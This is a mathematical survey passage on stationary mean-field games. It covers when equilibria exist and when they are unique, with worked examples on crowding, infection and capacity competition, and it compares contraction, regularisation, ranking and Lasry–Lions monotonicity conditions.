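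The formal map in the proof optimises the long-run average reward instead of the discounted reward, and its graph may not be closed. Suppose there is only one action, and agents move from state 1 to state 2 at rate d and back at rate 2d, where d is the distance between μ and some population μ₀. At any population other than μ₀, two thirds of agents end up in state 1. At μ₀ nobody moves, so every distribution is invariant and the map puts all agents in the state with the higher reward. The map's value therefore jumps at μ₀, and its graph is not closed there. The map F above avoids this problem because it includes every invariant distribution of every discounted best response. With rates in place of probabilities, the existence proof using F also proves Neumann's theorem.

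Elokda and colleagues instead reduce the stationary equilibria of a dynamic game to Nash equilibria of a static one. Their reduction relies on *single-stage deviations*, in which an agent chooses an action now and follows the population's policy π from next period on. Let Qᵖ(s,a;μ) be the value of such a deviation. If no such deviation is profitable in any state, the value of π satisfies the Bellman equation, so no other policy is better.

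Such a reduction can use the following static game. For each state s, a group of agents chooses among the actions in proportions π(·|s), and the payoff from action a is Qᵖ(s,a;μ). An additional, fictitious group chooses among the states in proportions μ, and its payoff from state s is the net inflow into that state, Γ(μ,π)(s) − μ(s).

In a Nash equilibrium, each group uses only choices with the highest payoff. For the first groups, this means π is optimal. For the fictitious group, it means every occupied state has the highest net inflow. The net inflows sum to zero, so the highest cannot be negative. If it were positive, every occupied state would gain agents, and since empty states cannot lose any, the sum would be positive. The highest net inflow is therefore zero, so all of them are zero and μ = Γ(μ,π).

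The payoffs are continuous, so the standard existence theorem for static games applies, and there is no need to check that a set of invariant distributions is convex. Classical population games apply to the steady states of an epidemic if the infected share is made the choice of an extra group, although *Epidemic Propagation under Evolutionary Behavioral Dynamics* (2022) treats these games as inapplicable to epidemics because that share changes over time.

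### What each assumption rules out

Without randomisation, F(μ) may not be convex. The crowding game has equilibria in the pure policies "always stay" and "always switch" only because it is symmetric. Suppose that agents at site 2 also pay a toll of 0.2. The sites are then equally good when −m = −(1 − m) − 0.2, or m = 0.6. Below 0.6 everyone targets site 1, and above it everyone targets site 2, so 0.6 is the only candidate for an equilibrium. The four pure policies lead to shares of 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, so reaching 0.6 requires randomisation. For example, agents at both sites can target site 1 with probability 0.625.

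An equilibrium may not exist if the reward is discontinuous in the population. Suppose that site 2 always gives a reward of 0, while site 1 gives 1 if its share of the population, m, is below ½ and −1 otherwise. When m is below ½, everyone targets site 1 and its share goes to 0.9. When m is ½ or more, everyone targets site 2 and site 1's share goes to 0.1. Agents are never indifferent, so allowing them to randomise does not help, and there is no equilibrium. The graph of the response is not closed, because the response is 0.9 for m arbitrarily close to ½ from below, but only 0.1 at ½ itself. If the reward instead falls steeply but continuously from 1 to −1 between m = 0.499 and m = 0.501, there is an equilibrium at m = ½. I would therefore treat such a failure as a sign that the reward is too crude near the cutoff.

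**Compactness.** With an unbounded state space, the population may have no invariant distribution. Suppose that, whatever anyone does, a firm's quality rises by one level with probability 0.6 and falls by one with probability 0.4, except that a firm at level 0 stays there instead of falling. The firms drift upwards forever, so no invariant distribution exists. Capping quality at a high level gives an invariant distribution with about a third of the firms at the cap, but raising the cap moves this distribution up with it. An equilibrium therefore exists for every cap but not without one, and a computation on a truncated state space could easily hide the problem.

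### Conditions for unbounded states

Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, give conditions on rewards and transitions that prevent this escape. They use the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem, an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. The convexity it requires comes either from randomising over finitely many actions or from having a unique optimal action. The new step is finding a compact set that contains every invariant distribution of every best response.

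Their main conditions concern large states:

- The extra reward from moving to a higher state must shrink to zero or below as the state grows, uniformly over actions and populations. Agents in very high states then care almost only about current rewards.
- The actions that are best for current rewards must make large states fall on average, again whatever the population.

Agents in high states therefore choose actions that bring them back down. The Foster–Lyapunov criterion, a standard test for Markov chains, uses this downward drift to bound the share of the population in very high states.

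The main example uses the product-quality profits described earlier, which are proportional to (x + 1)^θ, with a constant cost per unit of investment. An investment of a raises quality by one level with probability αa/(1 + αa), and quality depreciates by one level with probability δ. The expected change in quality is therefore αa/(1 + αa) − δ. With α = 1 and δ = 0.2, quality rises on average only if the firm invests more than 0.25.

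An equilibrium exists whenever θ is below 1. With θ = ½, moving from level 0 to level 1 raises √(x + 1) by 0.41, but moving from level 99 to level 100 raises it by only 0.05, so firms at high enough quality invest less than 0.25 and drift down. If θ is above 1, each level is worth more than the one before. Against any fixed population, very large firms then invest as much as they can, and if that maximum exceeds 0.25, they keep growing on average. At θ = 1, every level is worth the same, and the best response to a population of small firms may have no invariant distribution. The proof fails, although an equilibrium can still exist because rivals' growth reduces the value of each level.

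*Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* also considers spillovers, in which a firm learns from better rivals as if it had invested more itself. If a high-quality firm invests nothing, its quality must still drift down, even when its rivals are large, because otherwise firms could raise one another's quality without limit. With the same numbers, the largest possible spillover must therefore be worth less than 0.25 units of investment.

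Unbounded states also require a stricter notion of continuity. With θ = ½, moving only 1% of the firms to quality 10,000 raises the average of √(y + 1) by about 1. The paper therefore measures the distance between populations with a norm that gives larger states more weight.

### Average reward

Now suppose that agents maximise their long-run average reward. In a finite game where every policy has a single recurrent class at every population, a policy's average reward is Σₛ Σₐ z(s,a) r(s,a,μ), whatever state the agent starts in. For a fixed μ, the agent maximises this sum subject to the balance equations. This is a linear programme in z, so its solutions form a convex set. The solutions also have a closed graph because each policy's invariant distribution varies continuously with μ, and Kakutani's theorem applies as before. Neumann's formal map solves the continuous-time version of this problem,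 so it is suitable for average reward when every policy has a single recurrent class at every population.

Without such a condition, the graph can fail to be closed. Suppose that an unemployed agent can pay 0.5 per period to search, and each period of search has probability h of finding a permanent job that pays 1 per period. For any positive h, searching gives a long-run average payoff of 1, because the agent eventually finds a job and keeps it. At h = 0, the agent would pay 0.5 every period and never find a job, so doing nothing is better. If h depends on the population, the best response can therefore jump from searching to doing nothing without the two ever being equally good. An agent that discounts future payoffs would instead stop searching at some positive h, where it is indifferent between them.

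Więcek (2019) proves in *Discrete-Time Ergodic Mean-Field Games with Average Reward on Compact Spaces* that, under a strong ergodicity assumption, an equilibrium exists for compact state and action spaces, not just finite ones. Rewards and transitions may both depend on the joint distribution of states and actions. The minorization condition of Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues also suffices for the finite proof above, since it rules out two separate recurrent classes.

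The infection game still has an infection-free equilibrium under average reward. The other equilibrium moves to the lower threshold for protection, with 12.5% of agents infected and about 57% of healthy agents unprotected.

### Worst-case transitions

Agents may not know the transition probabilities exactly. In a *robust* game, each agent considers a set of possible transition kernels and maximises its value under the worst one. Two papers from 2026 define a stationary equilibrium of such a game differently.

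Wang (2026), in *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches*, defines an equilibrium as a triple (μ, π, p), where μ is the population distribution. The policy π has the best worst-case value at μ, the transition kernel p is a worst case for π, and μ stays constant when everyone uses π and transitions follow p. Wang proves that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are continuous in μ, and the sets of possible transition probabilities are nonempty, convex, compact and continuous in μ.

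The proof applies Kakutani's theorem to μ, π and p together. It maps (μ,π,p) to the set of triples consisting of an invariant distribution for π and p, a robust best response to μ, and a worst-case kernel at μ. Each of these three components ranges over a convex set when the inputs are fixed, so the proof does not need the frequencies z. Continuity of the uncertainty sets ensures that a limit of worst-case kernels is still a worst case. If a much worse kernel became possible only at the limiting population, the graph would not be closed. When each uncertainty set contains only one kernel, Wang's argument becomes another proof of the ordinary finite theorem.

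Suppose the infection rate in the infection game is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8, instead of exactly 0.6. The worst case for a healthy agent is 0.8, so protection is worth buying once x exceeds about 0.128. In Wang's equilibrium with infection, the population also experiences the rate of 0.8, and about 43% of healthy agents go unprotected. If the true rate is 0.6 and agents only fear that it is 0.8, the infected share is the same, but about 57% of healthy agents go unprotected. The same fixed-point argument proves that an equilibrium exists in this second case, with the true kernel in the balance equations and the feared kernel in the agents' decisions.

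Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty*, object to an earlier model because it makes the transition probabilities part of the equilibrium, as Wang's triple also does. They treat the probabilities as unknown features of the environment, so agents cannot predict the population's path and must respond to it as it unfolds. A strategy is then a rule that depends on the agent's own state and the current population. "Stationary" means that this rule does not change over time, even though the population may. The rule must be optimal from every state and every population.

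This is a more demanding object than a single distribution, so the existence result is weaker. Liang and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that equilibria exist with N agents, and they show that limits of these equilibria are equilibria of the mean-field game. But a convergent sequence of N-agent equilibria may not exist, because the rules could vary more and more sharply with the population as N grows. Liang and colleagues also solve one two-state mean-field example explicitly.

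## Uniqueness when the population's feedback is weak

The fixed-point theorems prove that an equilibrium exists but not that there is only one. The most direct way to prove uniqueness is to show that the map from the current population to next period's population, under the best response, is a contraction. A change in the current population changes the best response, which changes next period's population. If the resulting change is always smaller than the original one by some fixed factor, there cannot be two different equilibria.

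### The contraction condition

Let π_μ be the best response to μ, and let F(μ) = Γ(μ,π_μ) be next period's population when everyone uses it. The argument needs three Lipschitz constants:

- d₁ limits how fast the best response changes with the population.
- d₂ limits how fast next period's population changes with the policy, when today's population is fixed.
- d₃ limits how fast next period's population changes with today's, when the policy is fixed.

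If we change the policy first and the population second, we get

‖F(μ) − F(μ′)‖ ≤ d₂‖π_μ − π_μ′‖ + d₃‖μ − μ′‖ ≤ (d₁d₂ + d₃)‖μ − μ′‖.

If c = d₁d₂ + d₃ is below 1, the loop is a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point. After k iterations from any starting population, the distance to that point is at most cᵏ times the initial distance. Guo and colleagues prove existence and uniqueness this way, using joint distributions of states and actions. They start with time-varying paths, then adapt the argument to stationary equilibria.

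For example, in the crowding game with a quadratic penalty (κ = 1.44), the loop is F(m) = 0.9 − 0.8m, so the distance to the equilibrium at ½ falls by 20% per round. From m = 0.9 the share goes to 0.18, then 0.756, then 0.295. The three separate constants, d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0.8 and d₃ = 0.8, give 1.6, which is too large to show this convergence. The constant d₃ has to hold for every policy, including "always stay", but the best responses in this game ignore the agent's current site, so d₃ = 0 would be enough for them.

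The constants d₂ and d₃ follow from the transition probabilities. In the earlier notation, d₂ is K_a/2 and d₃ is K_μ + K_s/2 + K_a/2. Guo and colleagues assume that d₁ exists rather than deriving it from the rewards and transitions. Anahtarci and colleagues object that proving the contraction is the difficult part and that it should not be assumed. The assumption is least plausible with finitely many actions, the case Guo and colleagues consider for their learning algorithms. Their algorithm uses softmax policies, but its convergence theorem still assumes that the exact best response is Lipschitz.

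The uniqueness claim also has a gap. When several policies are optimal, Guo and colleagues let the analyst pick any one. The contraction then proves only that the loop with those picks has one fixed point. For example, if all rewards in the two-site game are zero and the analyst always picks "target site 1", the pick never changes, so d₁ = 0 and the condition holds with c = 0.8. The loop's only fixed point is m = 0.9. But every policy is optimal in this game, so every share from 0.1 to 0.9 is an equilibrium. The theorem holds if each population has only one best response.

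### Finitely many policies

Cui and Koeppl show why the condition usually fails for exact best responses. They prove that if the selected best responses come from a finite set of policies, the loop of a finite-horizon game is either constant or not Lipschitz.

The proof depends on fixing the starting distribution, because the policy then determines the population's whole path. Finitely many policies can therefore produce only finitely many paths. A continuous map on paths that takes only finitely many values must be constant, because a straight line joins any two paths.

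The theorem covers the usual ways of breaking ties. Always picking one optimal action can produce only finitely many policies. Giving all tied actions equal probability also produces only finitely many, because only finitely many sets of actions could tie.

In a stationary game, the result depends on which population map is used in the loop. The proof carries over directly to the long-run map if each policy has a single steady state, because that steady state depends only on the policy. In the machine-repair example, the long-run loop gives 80% of machines working when nobody rushes and 90% when everybody does, with a jump in between.

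The proof does not carry over to the one-step map, because next period's population depends on today's population as well as on the policy. Suppose a rushed repair costs 100 instead of 1, so nobody ever chooses one. Only one policy is then ever used, but the share of machines that are down still moves from b to 0.1 + 0.5b. This map is continuous but not constant, and it is a contraction.

A weaker statement holds for the one-step map. If the selected policy switches from π to π′ at some population μ, the loop is continuous there only if Γ(μ,π) = Γ(μ,π′). This can happen when the two policies differ only in empty states, or only in actions that lead to the same next states. In most games, though, the switch changes the next population. With the original repair cost, the switch comes when 85% of machines are working, and the share working next period is 90% if owners rush and 82.5% if they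 don't. The frozen-kernel map behaves like the long-run map when transitions don't depend on the population, and otherwise like the one-step map.

An exact best response can give a contraction in a stationary game, but mostly when the population has little influence on what agents do. Cui and Koeppl add that a loop can converge without being a contraction, and that contraction is impossible whenever agents can coordinate on more than one outcome, as when a herd of animals could settle on any of several hunting grounds.

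### What regularisation can and cannot do

Regularisation makes the best response single-valued and Lipschitz. If Q changes by at most K_Q‖μ − μ′‖₁, then the softmax policy has d₁ = K_Q/τ. When d₃ is below 1, the contraction condition becomes

τ > K_Q d₂/(1 − d₃).

A higher temperature weakens only the feedback through agents' decisions. It does not reduce d₃, and the infection game shows that this can matter at every temperature. Let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) be the logistic function. When almost nobody is infected, protection costs 0.2 and has almost no benefit, so a share of about σ(0.2/τ) of healthy agents go unprotected. When the infected share is near zero, it therefore grows by a factor of 0.7 + 0.6σ(0.2/τ) per period, which is always above 1 because σ(0.2/τ) is above ½.

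The infected share thus rises when it is small but falls when everyone is infected, so it must stay constant at some level in between. The infection-free population is still an equilibrium too, so the smoothed game has at least two equilibria, however high the temperature.

*Provable Fictitious Play for General Mean-Field Games* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives uniqueness of the equilibrium as a reason for adding entropy to a stationary game. Entropy alone guarantees a unique best response to each population, but guaranteeing a unique equilibrium requires a further condition, such as contraction.

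Games with a fixed starting distribution are easier in this respect, because the policy alone determines the path and there is no d₃. Cui and Koeppl prove that a high enough temperature always gives a contraction in these games. With two actions and a uniform reference policy, it is enough for τ to exceed the product of two Lipschitz constants, that of Q as a function of the path and that of the path as a function of the policy. For |A| actions, their proof multiplies this threshold by |A|(|A| − 1)/2, or 45 for ten actions. This factor comes from the method of proof, because the Lipschitz constant of softmax is 1/τ for any number of actions. Akbaş and colleagues note that, in the available results for these games, the required regularisation also grows with the number of periods.

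Cui and Koeppl test their threshold on a version of the left-right game in which the penalty for going right is twice as large. The theorem guarantees convergence for τ above 1, and in their computations the iteration converged for τ from 0.7 upwards. If a share m goes left, the softmax response is F(m) = σ((2 − 3m)/τ), whose slope is at most 0.75/τ in absolute value. The map is therefore a contraction exactly when τ is above 0.75, so the general theorem is nearly sharp in this game.

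### Explicit constants for stationary games

Anahtarci and colleagues prove a contraction for discounted stationary games instead of assuming one. They use a single constant K₁ for the transitions. An agent's next-state distribution changes by at most K₁ when its state changes, by at most 2K₁ when its action changes, and by at most K₁‖μ − μ′‖₁ when the population changes. A constant L₁ limits the changes in the reward in the same way. As before, the Lipschitz constant of Q is then

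K_Q = L₁/[(1 − γ)(1 − ½γK₁)],

and the Lipschitz constant of the whole loop is at most

(3K₁/2)(1 + K_Q/ρ).

Here ρ measures how strongly convex the regulariser is, and it equals τ when the regulariser is τ times negative entropy.

Let d = ‖μ − μ′‖₁. When the population changes from μ to μ′, an agent's transition probabilities change by at most K₁d directly and by at most K₁(K_Q/ρ)d through the policy, for a total of at most K₁(1 + K_Q/ρ)d. A share d/2 of the agents also start from different states. The next-state distributions of two agents in different states differ by at most K₁(1 + K_Q/ρ), both because of the states themselves and because the policy may differ between them. This adds at most (d/2)K₁(1 + K_Q/ρ), which brings the total to (3/2)K₁(1 + K_Q/ρ)d and explains the factor 3/2 in the formula.

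Even with unlimited regularisation, the constant stays above 3K₁/2, so the theorem requires K₁ < 2/3. This limits how much agents can control their own next state, whether or not they affect one another. The theorem does not apply if the choice of action can move more than two thirds of the probability from some next states to others.

Akbaş and colleagues prove a corresponding result for average reward. The minorization condition again takes the place of discounting, and ε is the probability that all next-state distributions share. The Lipschitz constant of the loop is at most

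K₁ + (K₁L₁/(ετ))(1 + K₁/ε) + 1 − ε.

The K₁ on the left is the direct effect of the population on transitions, and the middle term is its effect through the softmax policy. The remaining 1 − ε limits how much of an existing difference between two populations can survive one period, since the common component ε is the same for both. The sum is below 1 when

K₁ < ε and τ > K₁L₁(ε + K₁)/[ε²(ε − K₁)].

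The condition K₁ < ε restricts how strongly transitions depend on the agent's own state and action, as well as on the population. This makes it more restrictive than the interpretation given by Akbaş and colleagues, who treat it as a limit on the population's effect. The two-site game fails the condition even though its transitions don't depend on the population at all. The choice of target changes the next-state distribution by 1.6, so K₁ = 0.8, while ε = 0.2.

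The temperature threshold falls towards zero as K₁ does. If agents have little control over where they go and little effect on one another's transitions, a small amount of smoothing is enough for uniqueness.

### Several populations, and games that change over time

With several populations, each one responds to the others as well as to itself. Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms*, put the bounds on these effects into a matrix and require its largest eigenvalue to be below 1. To state the result, let bᵢ = K₁(1 + K_Q/ρ), calculated with the constants of population i. The condition is then equivalent to

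Σᵢ bᵢ/(1 − ½bᵢ) < 1, with every bᵢ below 2.

For one population, this reduces to 3b/2 < 1, the condition of Anahtarci and colleagues, so the new result does not relax the stationary condition in that case. With several populations, however, weak feedback in one can offset strong feedback in another. If b₁ = 0.6 and b₂ = 0.1, for example, the bounds allow a single round of the loop to enlarge a difference in the first population by a factor of 1.5. But the sum in the condition is about 0.96, so all differences shrink over enough rounds. The paper calls such a loop *eventually* contractive, and this is enough for a unique equilibrium and convergence to it.

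The total feedback still has to be small. With N identical populations the condition is b < 1/(N + ½), so b must be below 0.4 for two populations and below about 0.095 for ten.

The same paper gives a weaker condition for games with a fixed starting distribution and any finite number of periods. It measures the distance between two paths with weights that grow or shrink geometrically over time, at a rate the analyst chooses. Equal weights give the stationary condition. It makes sense that the stationary condition is stricter, because a population can have only one path from each starting distribution and still have several steady states, as in the infection game when nobody can buy protection. The weaker condition would not help with the two-site game, because the best choice of weights reduces 3K₁/2 only from 1.2 to 1.08.

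*Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games* also deals with time-varying paths, not stationary equilibria. Contraction conditions in continuous time typically become stricter as the horizon gets longer, but this paper proves that a single condition covers every horizon if the discount rate and the temperature are high enough. The discount rate has to be very high, more than four times the fastest rate at which agents leave a state, even before accounting for the population's effect on those rates. If agents leave their state once a year on average, a reward one year ahead would have a weight below e⁻⁴, or less than 2%.

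### How the conditions perform in the crowding game

With softmax policies, the loop of the crowding game is

F(x) = 0.1 + 0.8σ(0.72(1 − 2x)/τ),

where x is the share of agents at site 1. The slope is steepest at x = ½, where its size is 0.8 × ¼ × 1.44/τ = 0.288/τ. The loop is therefore a contraction exactly when τ is above 0.288.

The general formula τ > K_Q d₂/(1 − d₃) requires a much larger τ. The discounted bound on Q gives K_Q = 5, and d₂ and d₃ are both 0.8, so τ has to exceed 5 × 0.8/0.2 = 20. Part of the gap comes from d₃, which is zero for the policies that agents actually use. Setting d₃ to zero would lower the threshold to 4. The rest comes from the bound on Q, which allows each action's value to change by 0.1 when x rises by one percentage point. But softmax responds only to the difference between the two actions' values, which changes by 0.0144.

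The constant of Anahtarci and colleagues is at least 3K₁/2 = 1.2 here, so their condition fails at every temperature. The average-reward condition also fails, because K₁ is above ε. Both conditions can hold if agents have less control over where they land. The table gives the temperatures each condition requires when an agent lands at its target with probability 0.9, as in the original game, and with probability 0.7.

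| Condition | Landing probability 0.9 | Landing probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, exact slope | 0.288 | 0.072 |
| Discounted, general d₁, d₂, d₃ bounds | 20 | 3.3 |
| Discounted, Anahtarci and colleagues | Fails at every τ | 18.3 |
| Average reward, exact slope | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Average reward, Akbaş and colleagues | Fails at every τ | 5.6 |

Even a test based on the exact slope misses some cases where the equilibrium is unique. F decreases as x rises, so its graph crosses the diagonal only once, at x = ½ by symmetry. The smoothed crowding game therefore has a unique equilibrium at every temperature τ, although iteration cycles instead of converging when τ is below 0.288.

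Sharper Lipschitz bounds could not prove uniqueness for the crowding version when τ is below 0.288. The gathering version has the same Lipschitz constants, because the two games differ only in the sign of the reward. Its slope at ½ is +0.288/τ, which is above 1 when τ is below 0.288, and there are then further equilibria on either side of ½. A condition that uses only the sizes of the constants holds for both games or for neither, so a proof of uniqueness for the crowding version below 0.288 must also use the fact that agents avoid crowds.

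Where the contraction theorems apply, they apply to the smoothed game rather than the original. At τ = 0.3, the even split is the only equilibrium of the smoothed gathering game, while the original game also has equilibria with 90% of agents at one site. In their literature review, Akbaş and colleagues report a related objection from Yardim and colleagues that contraction guarantees need heavy regularisation, which biases the equilibrium.

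This bias does not show in the crowding version because the equilibrium there is at ½ with or without smoothing. It appears if agents at site 2 again pay a toll of 0.2, which puts 60% of the population at site 1 in the original game. The toll changes only one of the discounted thresholds for τ, that of Anahtarci and colleagues. At τ = 0.3, just above the exact threshold, the smoothed equilibrium has about 55% of agents at site 1. At τ = 20, where the general bounds first guarantee a contraction, it has 50.1%, so the toll has almost no effect on where agents go.

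## Uniqueness from ordering and monotonicity, and games with several equilibria

The crowding game and the gathering game can have the same Lipschitz constants, so a sharper uniqueness proof must use the direction in which agents respond to the population. One type of proof ranks populations from low to high and shows that agents respond to a higher population in ways that lower it. Another supposes that there are two equilibria and compares what agents in each would earn by using the other's policy.

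### Ranking populations

Suppose states are ordered from low to high, as with capacity or product quality. One distribution *stochastically dominates* another if every increasing function of the state has at least as high an average under it. When states are numbers, this means that the dominating distribution has at least as large a share of agents above every level. With three quality levels, the shares (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) dominate (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), since 80% of agents rather than 60% are above the bottom level, and 50% rather than 30% are at the top. Neither (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) nor (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) dominates the other.

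Let N(s,μ) be the distribution of next period's state for an agent who is now in state s and plays the best response to μ. Light and Weintraub prove that a game has at most one equilibrium if it meets four conditions:

1. Each population has a single best response, and the game is X-ergodic, so every frozen chain converges to a single invariant distribution.
2. N(s,μ) rises with s, in the sense of stochastic dominance.
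3. There is a ranking that can compare any two populations. It places a population at least as high as any that it dominates, and it ties two populations only if they give the same rewards and transition probabilities.
4. N(s,μ) falls as μ rises in this ranking.

To prove this, suppose that μ₁ and μ₂ are both equilibria and that μ₂ ranks at least as high as μ₁. Let two groups of agents start from the same distribution. The first group behaves as if the population were μ₁ forever, and the second as if it were μ₂. After one period, the first group's distribution dominates the second's, by condition 4. It still does in every later period, because the first group starts the period higher (condition 2) and moves to a higher distribution from any given state (condition 4). By X-ergodicity, the first group's distribution converges to μ₁ and the second's to μ₂. Limits preserve dominance, so μ₁ dominates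 μ₂.

By condition 3, μ₁ then ranks at least as high as μ₂, so the two populations rank equally. Agents face the same rewards and transition probabilities in both, so they choose the same policy and follow the same chain. That chain has only one invariant distribution, so μ₁ = μ₂.

The smoothed crowding game meets all four conditions if we call site 1 the higher state and rank populations by their share there. The probability of targeting site 1 doesn't depend on an agent's own site, and it falls as site 1 fills up. The theorem therefore covers every temperature, including those too low for a contraction. The gathering game fails condition 4. So does the infection game, because near x = 0 a rise in the infected share increases a healthy agent's risk by more than extra protection reduces it.

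### Capacity, savings and reputation

In the capacity competition model, Light and Weintraub rank industries by average output. When rivals produce more, the price is lower and extra capacity earns less, so firms invest less, which gives condition 4.

Condition 2 is less obvious. In this model, a larger firm invests no more than a smaller one, although Light and Weintraub describe firms in all their models as investing more when their own state is higher. The value of capacity is concave, so the larger firm gains less from adding capacity. The condition still holds because the larger firm never cuts investment so far that its expected capacity falls below the smaller firm's. If it did, its marginal value of capacity would be higher than the smaller firm's, and so would its marginal return on investment, since k(a) is concave. It would then gain by investing more.

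The same argument applies to the quality model, with the ranking given by the average of (y + 1)^θ. The theorem on these two models also requires the conditions that keep capacity bounded and prevent firms from getting stuck at zero.

When the state has two components, N may need to rise with only one of them. In the online market, a seller's state is an average rating and a number of reviews. A seller with an average of 2 who receives a 4 moves up to 3 if the old average came from one review, but only to 2.2 if it came from nine. More reviews can therefore lead to a lower rating next period, so condition 2 fails for the state as a whole. It holds for the rating alone, and Light and Weintraub prove that this is enough.

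They use the same extension for savings models, in which a household's state is its savings and labour productivity. Households with more savings now also have more next period. Under certain conditions, they save less when others save more, because larger total savings lower the interest rate. Some such conditions are necessary because a lower rate makes saving less rewarding but also reduces savers' income, which can lead them to save more.

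### How the equilibrium moves

The same comparison shows how a unique equilibrium changes with a parameter of the game. Suppose that increasing a parameter e raises N(s,μ) for every fixed s and μ. Light and Weintraub prove that the equilibrium then rises in the ranking as e rises. If it fell instead, the higher e and the lower-ranked population would both lead agents to move to higher states. By the same argument as before, the new equilibrium would then dominate the old one, contradicting the assumption that it fell.

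In the capacity model, a higher cost of investment lowers average output, while more patient firms or a larger market raise it. These results are not trivial, because each change sets off an opposing reaction. When investment becomes more expensive, for example, firms cut back and the price rises, which encourages investment again. The theorem guarantees that the opposing reaction never outweighs the original effect.

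In the crowding game with τ = 0.3, a toll of 0.2 at site 2 would raise site 1's share from 50% to 59.4% if agents kept expecting an even split. In equilibrium the share rises only to 54.9%, because crowding offsets about half of the toll's direct effect.

The theorem applies only to the ranking. It predicts that average output falls when investment costs rise, but not that the share of firms above each capacity level falls.

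### If some populations can't be ranked

Without a complete ranking, the other conditions still imply that no equilibrium ranks strictly above another. Suppose that rewards depend on average capacity and transitions on average quality, and that one population ranks above another only if it is at least as high on both. Two equilibria can then coexist only if one has the higher average capacity and the other the higher average quality. Light and Weintraub suggest using this result to study games with several equilibria.

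### Two related uniqueness proofs

Light and Weintraub say their approach can reproduce an earlier uniqueness result for Hopenhayn's model of entry and exit. The argument is simplest when input prices are fixed and some firms enter every period. A higher output price makes a new firm more valuable, so only one price makes its expected value equal to the cost of entry. That price determines when firms close, and therefore how much each cohort of entrants produces over its lifetime. Demand at that price determines how many firms enter.

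Huang and Ma prove uniqueness in a game that fails condition 2. An agent's state is its unfitness, a number between 0 and 1 that drifts upwards at random. In each period the agent can make an effort, at a cost, to return to 0. Its running cost is R₁(x)R₂(z), where x is its own unfitness, z is the population average, and both functions are increasing. The best response is to make the effort when x reaches a threshold. An agent just above the threshold is therefore at 0 next period, while one just below it has a state above 0, so next period's state is not increasing in the current one.

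However, a threshold is a single number, which allows another argument for uniqueness. Dividing all costs by R₂(z) turns the agent's problem into one with running cost R₁(x) and effort cost divided by R₂(z). A less fit population therefore has the same effect as a lower effort cost, so agents act sooner. This lowers the population average or leaves it unchanged, so two different averages cannot both be equilibria.

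In the numerical example, agents act when their unfitness reaches 0.485, and the population average is 0.346. The effort cost is 0.5, slightly below the 0.54 that the existence theorem requires, but an equilibrium still exists, and the argument above shows that it is unique. Raising the effort cost by 0.01 raises the threshold by about 0.012 and the average by about 0.003. The total discounted cost of an agent who starts at 0 rises by about 0.046, partly because the other agents are less fit.

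### The Lasry–Lions condition

A complete ranking is hard to find when states have no natural order, as in a crowding game with three sites. The condition of Lasry and Lions doesn't need one. *Bench-MFG* (2026), a set of test problems for learning algorithms, states it for discrete games whose reward is the sum of a part that ignores the population and a part g(s,μ) that ignores the action. The game is strictly monotone if

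Σₛ [μ₁(s) − μ₂(s)] [g(s,μ₁) − g(s,μ₂)] < 0

for any two different populations μ₁ and μ₂. Roughly, the states that gain agents become less attractive. With any number of sites, the crowding reward −μ(s) makes the sum −Σ(μ₁ − μ₂)², which is negative. The gathering reward makes it positive.

Light and Weintraub write that this condition does not hold in their applications, but the capacity model satisfies at least the weak version, with ≤ in place of <. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the average outputs of two industries, the sum is [p(Q₁) − p(Q₂)](Q₁ − Q₂). This is negative whenever the two prices differ, because the price falls as output rises.

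The uniqueness proof is short if agents maximise their long-run average reward, transitions do not depend on the population, and every policy has a single recurrent class. Let (μ₁,π₁) and (μ₂,π₂) be two equilibria, and let zᵢ(s,a) = μᵢ(s)πᵢ(a|s) be the corresponding state-action frequencies.

1. An agent in the first population could use π₂ instead of π₁. Its long-run frequencies would then be z₂, because transitions are the same in both populations. Since π₁ is optimal, Σz₁r(s,a,μ₁) ≥ Σz₂r(s,a,μ₁).
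2. In the same way, Σz₂r(s,a,μ₂) ≥ Σz₁r(s,a,μ₂).
3. Adding the two inequalities gives Σ(z₁ − z₂)[r(s,a,μ₁) − r(s,a,μ₂)] ≥ 0.
4. The part of the reward that ignores the population cancels, which leaves the Lasry–Lions sum. The sum is therefore at least zero, and strict monotonicity implies μ₁ = μ₂.

The proof allows ties between actions and does not use a contraction or smoothing. *Long time behavior of the master equation in mean-field game theory* (Cardaliaguet and Porretta, 2017) describes a continuous-time counterpart.

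It shows only that the population is unique. The crowding game has many equilibrium policies, and *The selection problem for some first-order stationary mean-field games* (2019) notes that even the value function may not be unique where there are no agents. Strictness also matters, because in the two-site game with all rewards equal to zero, the Lasry–Lions sum is always zero and there is a whole range of equilibria. *On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (2022) notes more generally that the condition typically gives the game a unique value but can leave several equilibria.

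### Transitions that depend on the population

Step 1 fails if transitions depend on the population, because an agent who uses π₂ among agents distributed as μ₁ does not generate the frequencies z₂. The infection game shows that uniqueness can fail too. Suppose each agent also loses 0.01 times the share of the population in its own state. The game is now strictly monotone, but the infection-free population is still an equilibrium, and so is one with about 17.3% infected.

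Stronger monotonicity can compensate for this dependence, at least in time-varying games. *A uniqueness result for finite-state mean field games with non-separable Hamiltonian* (2026) considers games with d states, a fixed starting distribution and a finite horizon. It measures the strength of monotonicity by the largest C for which the sum (with costs in place of rewards) is at least C‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₁². Uniqueness holds if

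C > d(d − 1)(9L² + 2DL),

where L limits the population's effect on transitions and D is the largest difference in value between states. The required strength grows roughly with the square of the number of states, even if L and D stay the same.

### What discounting changes

With discounting, the proof fails even if transitions do not depend on the population. An agent who deviates from π₁ to π₂ starts from μ₁ and only gradually approaches μ₂. Discounting gives the early periods more weight, so the agent's discounted time across states does not follow the distribution μ₂ that step 1 requires.

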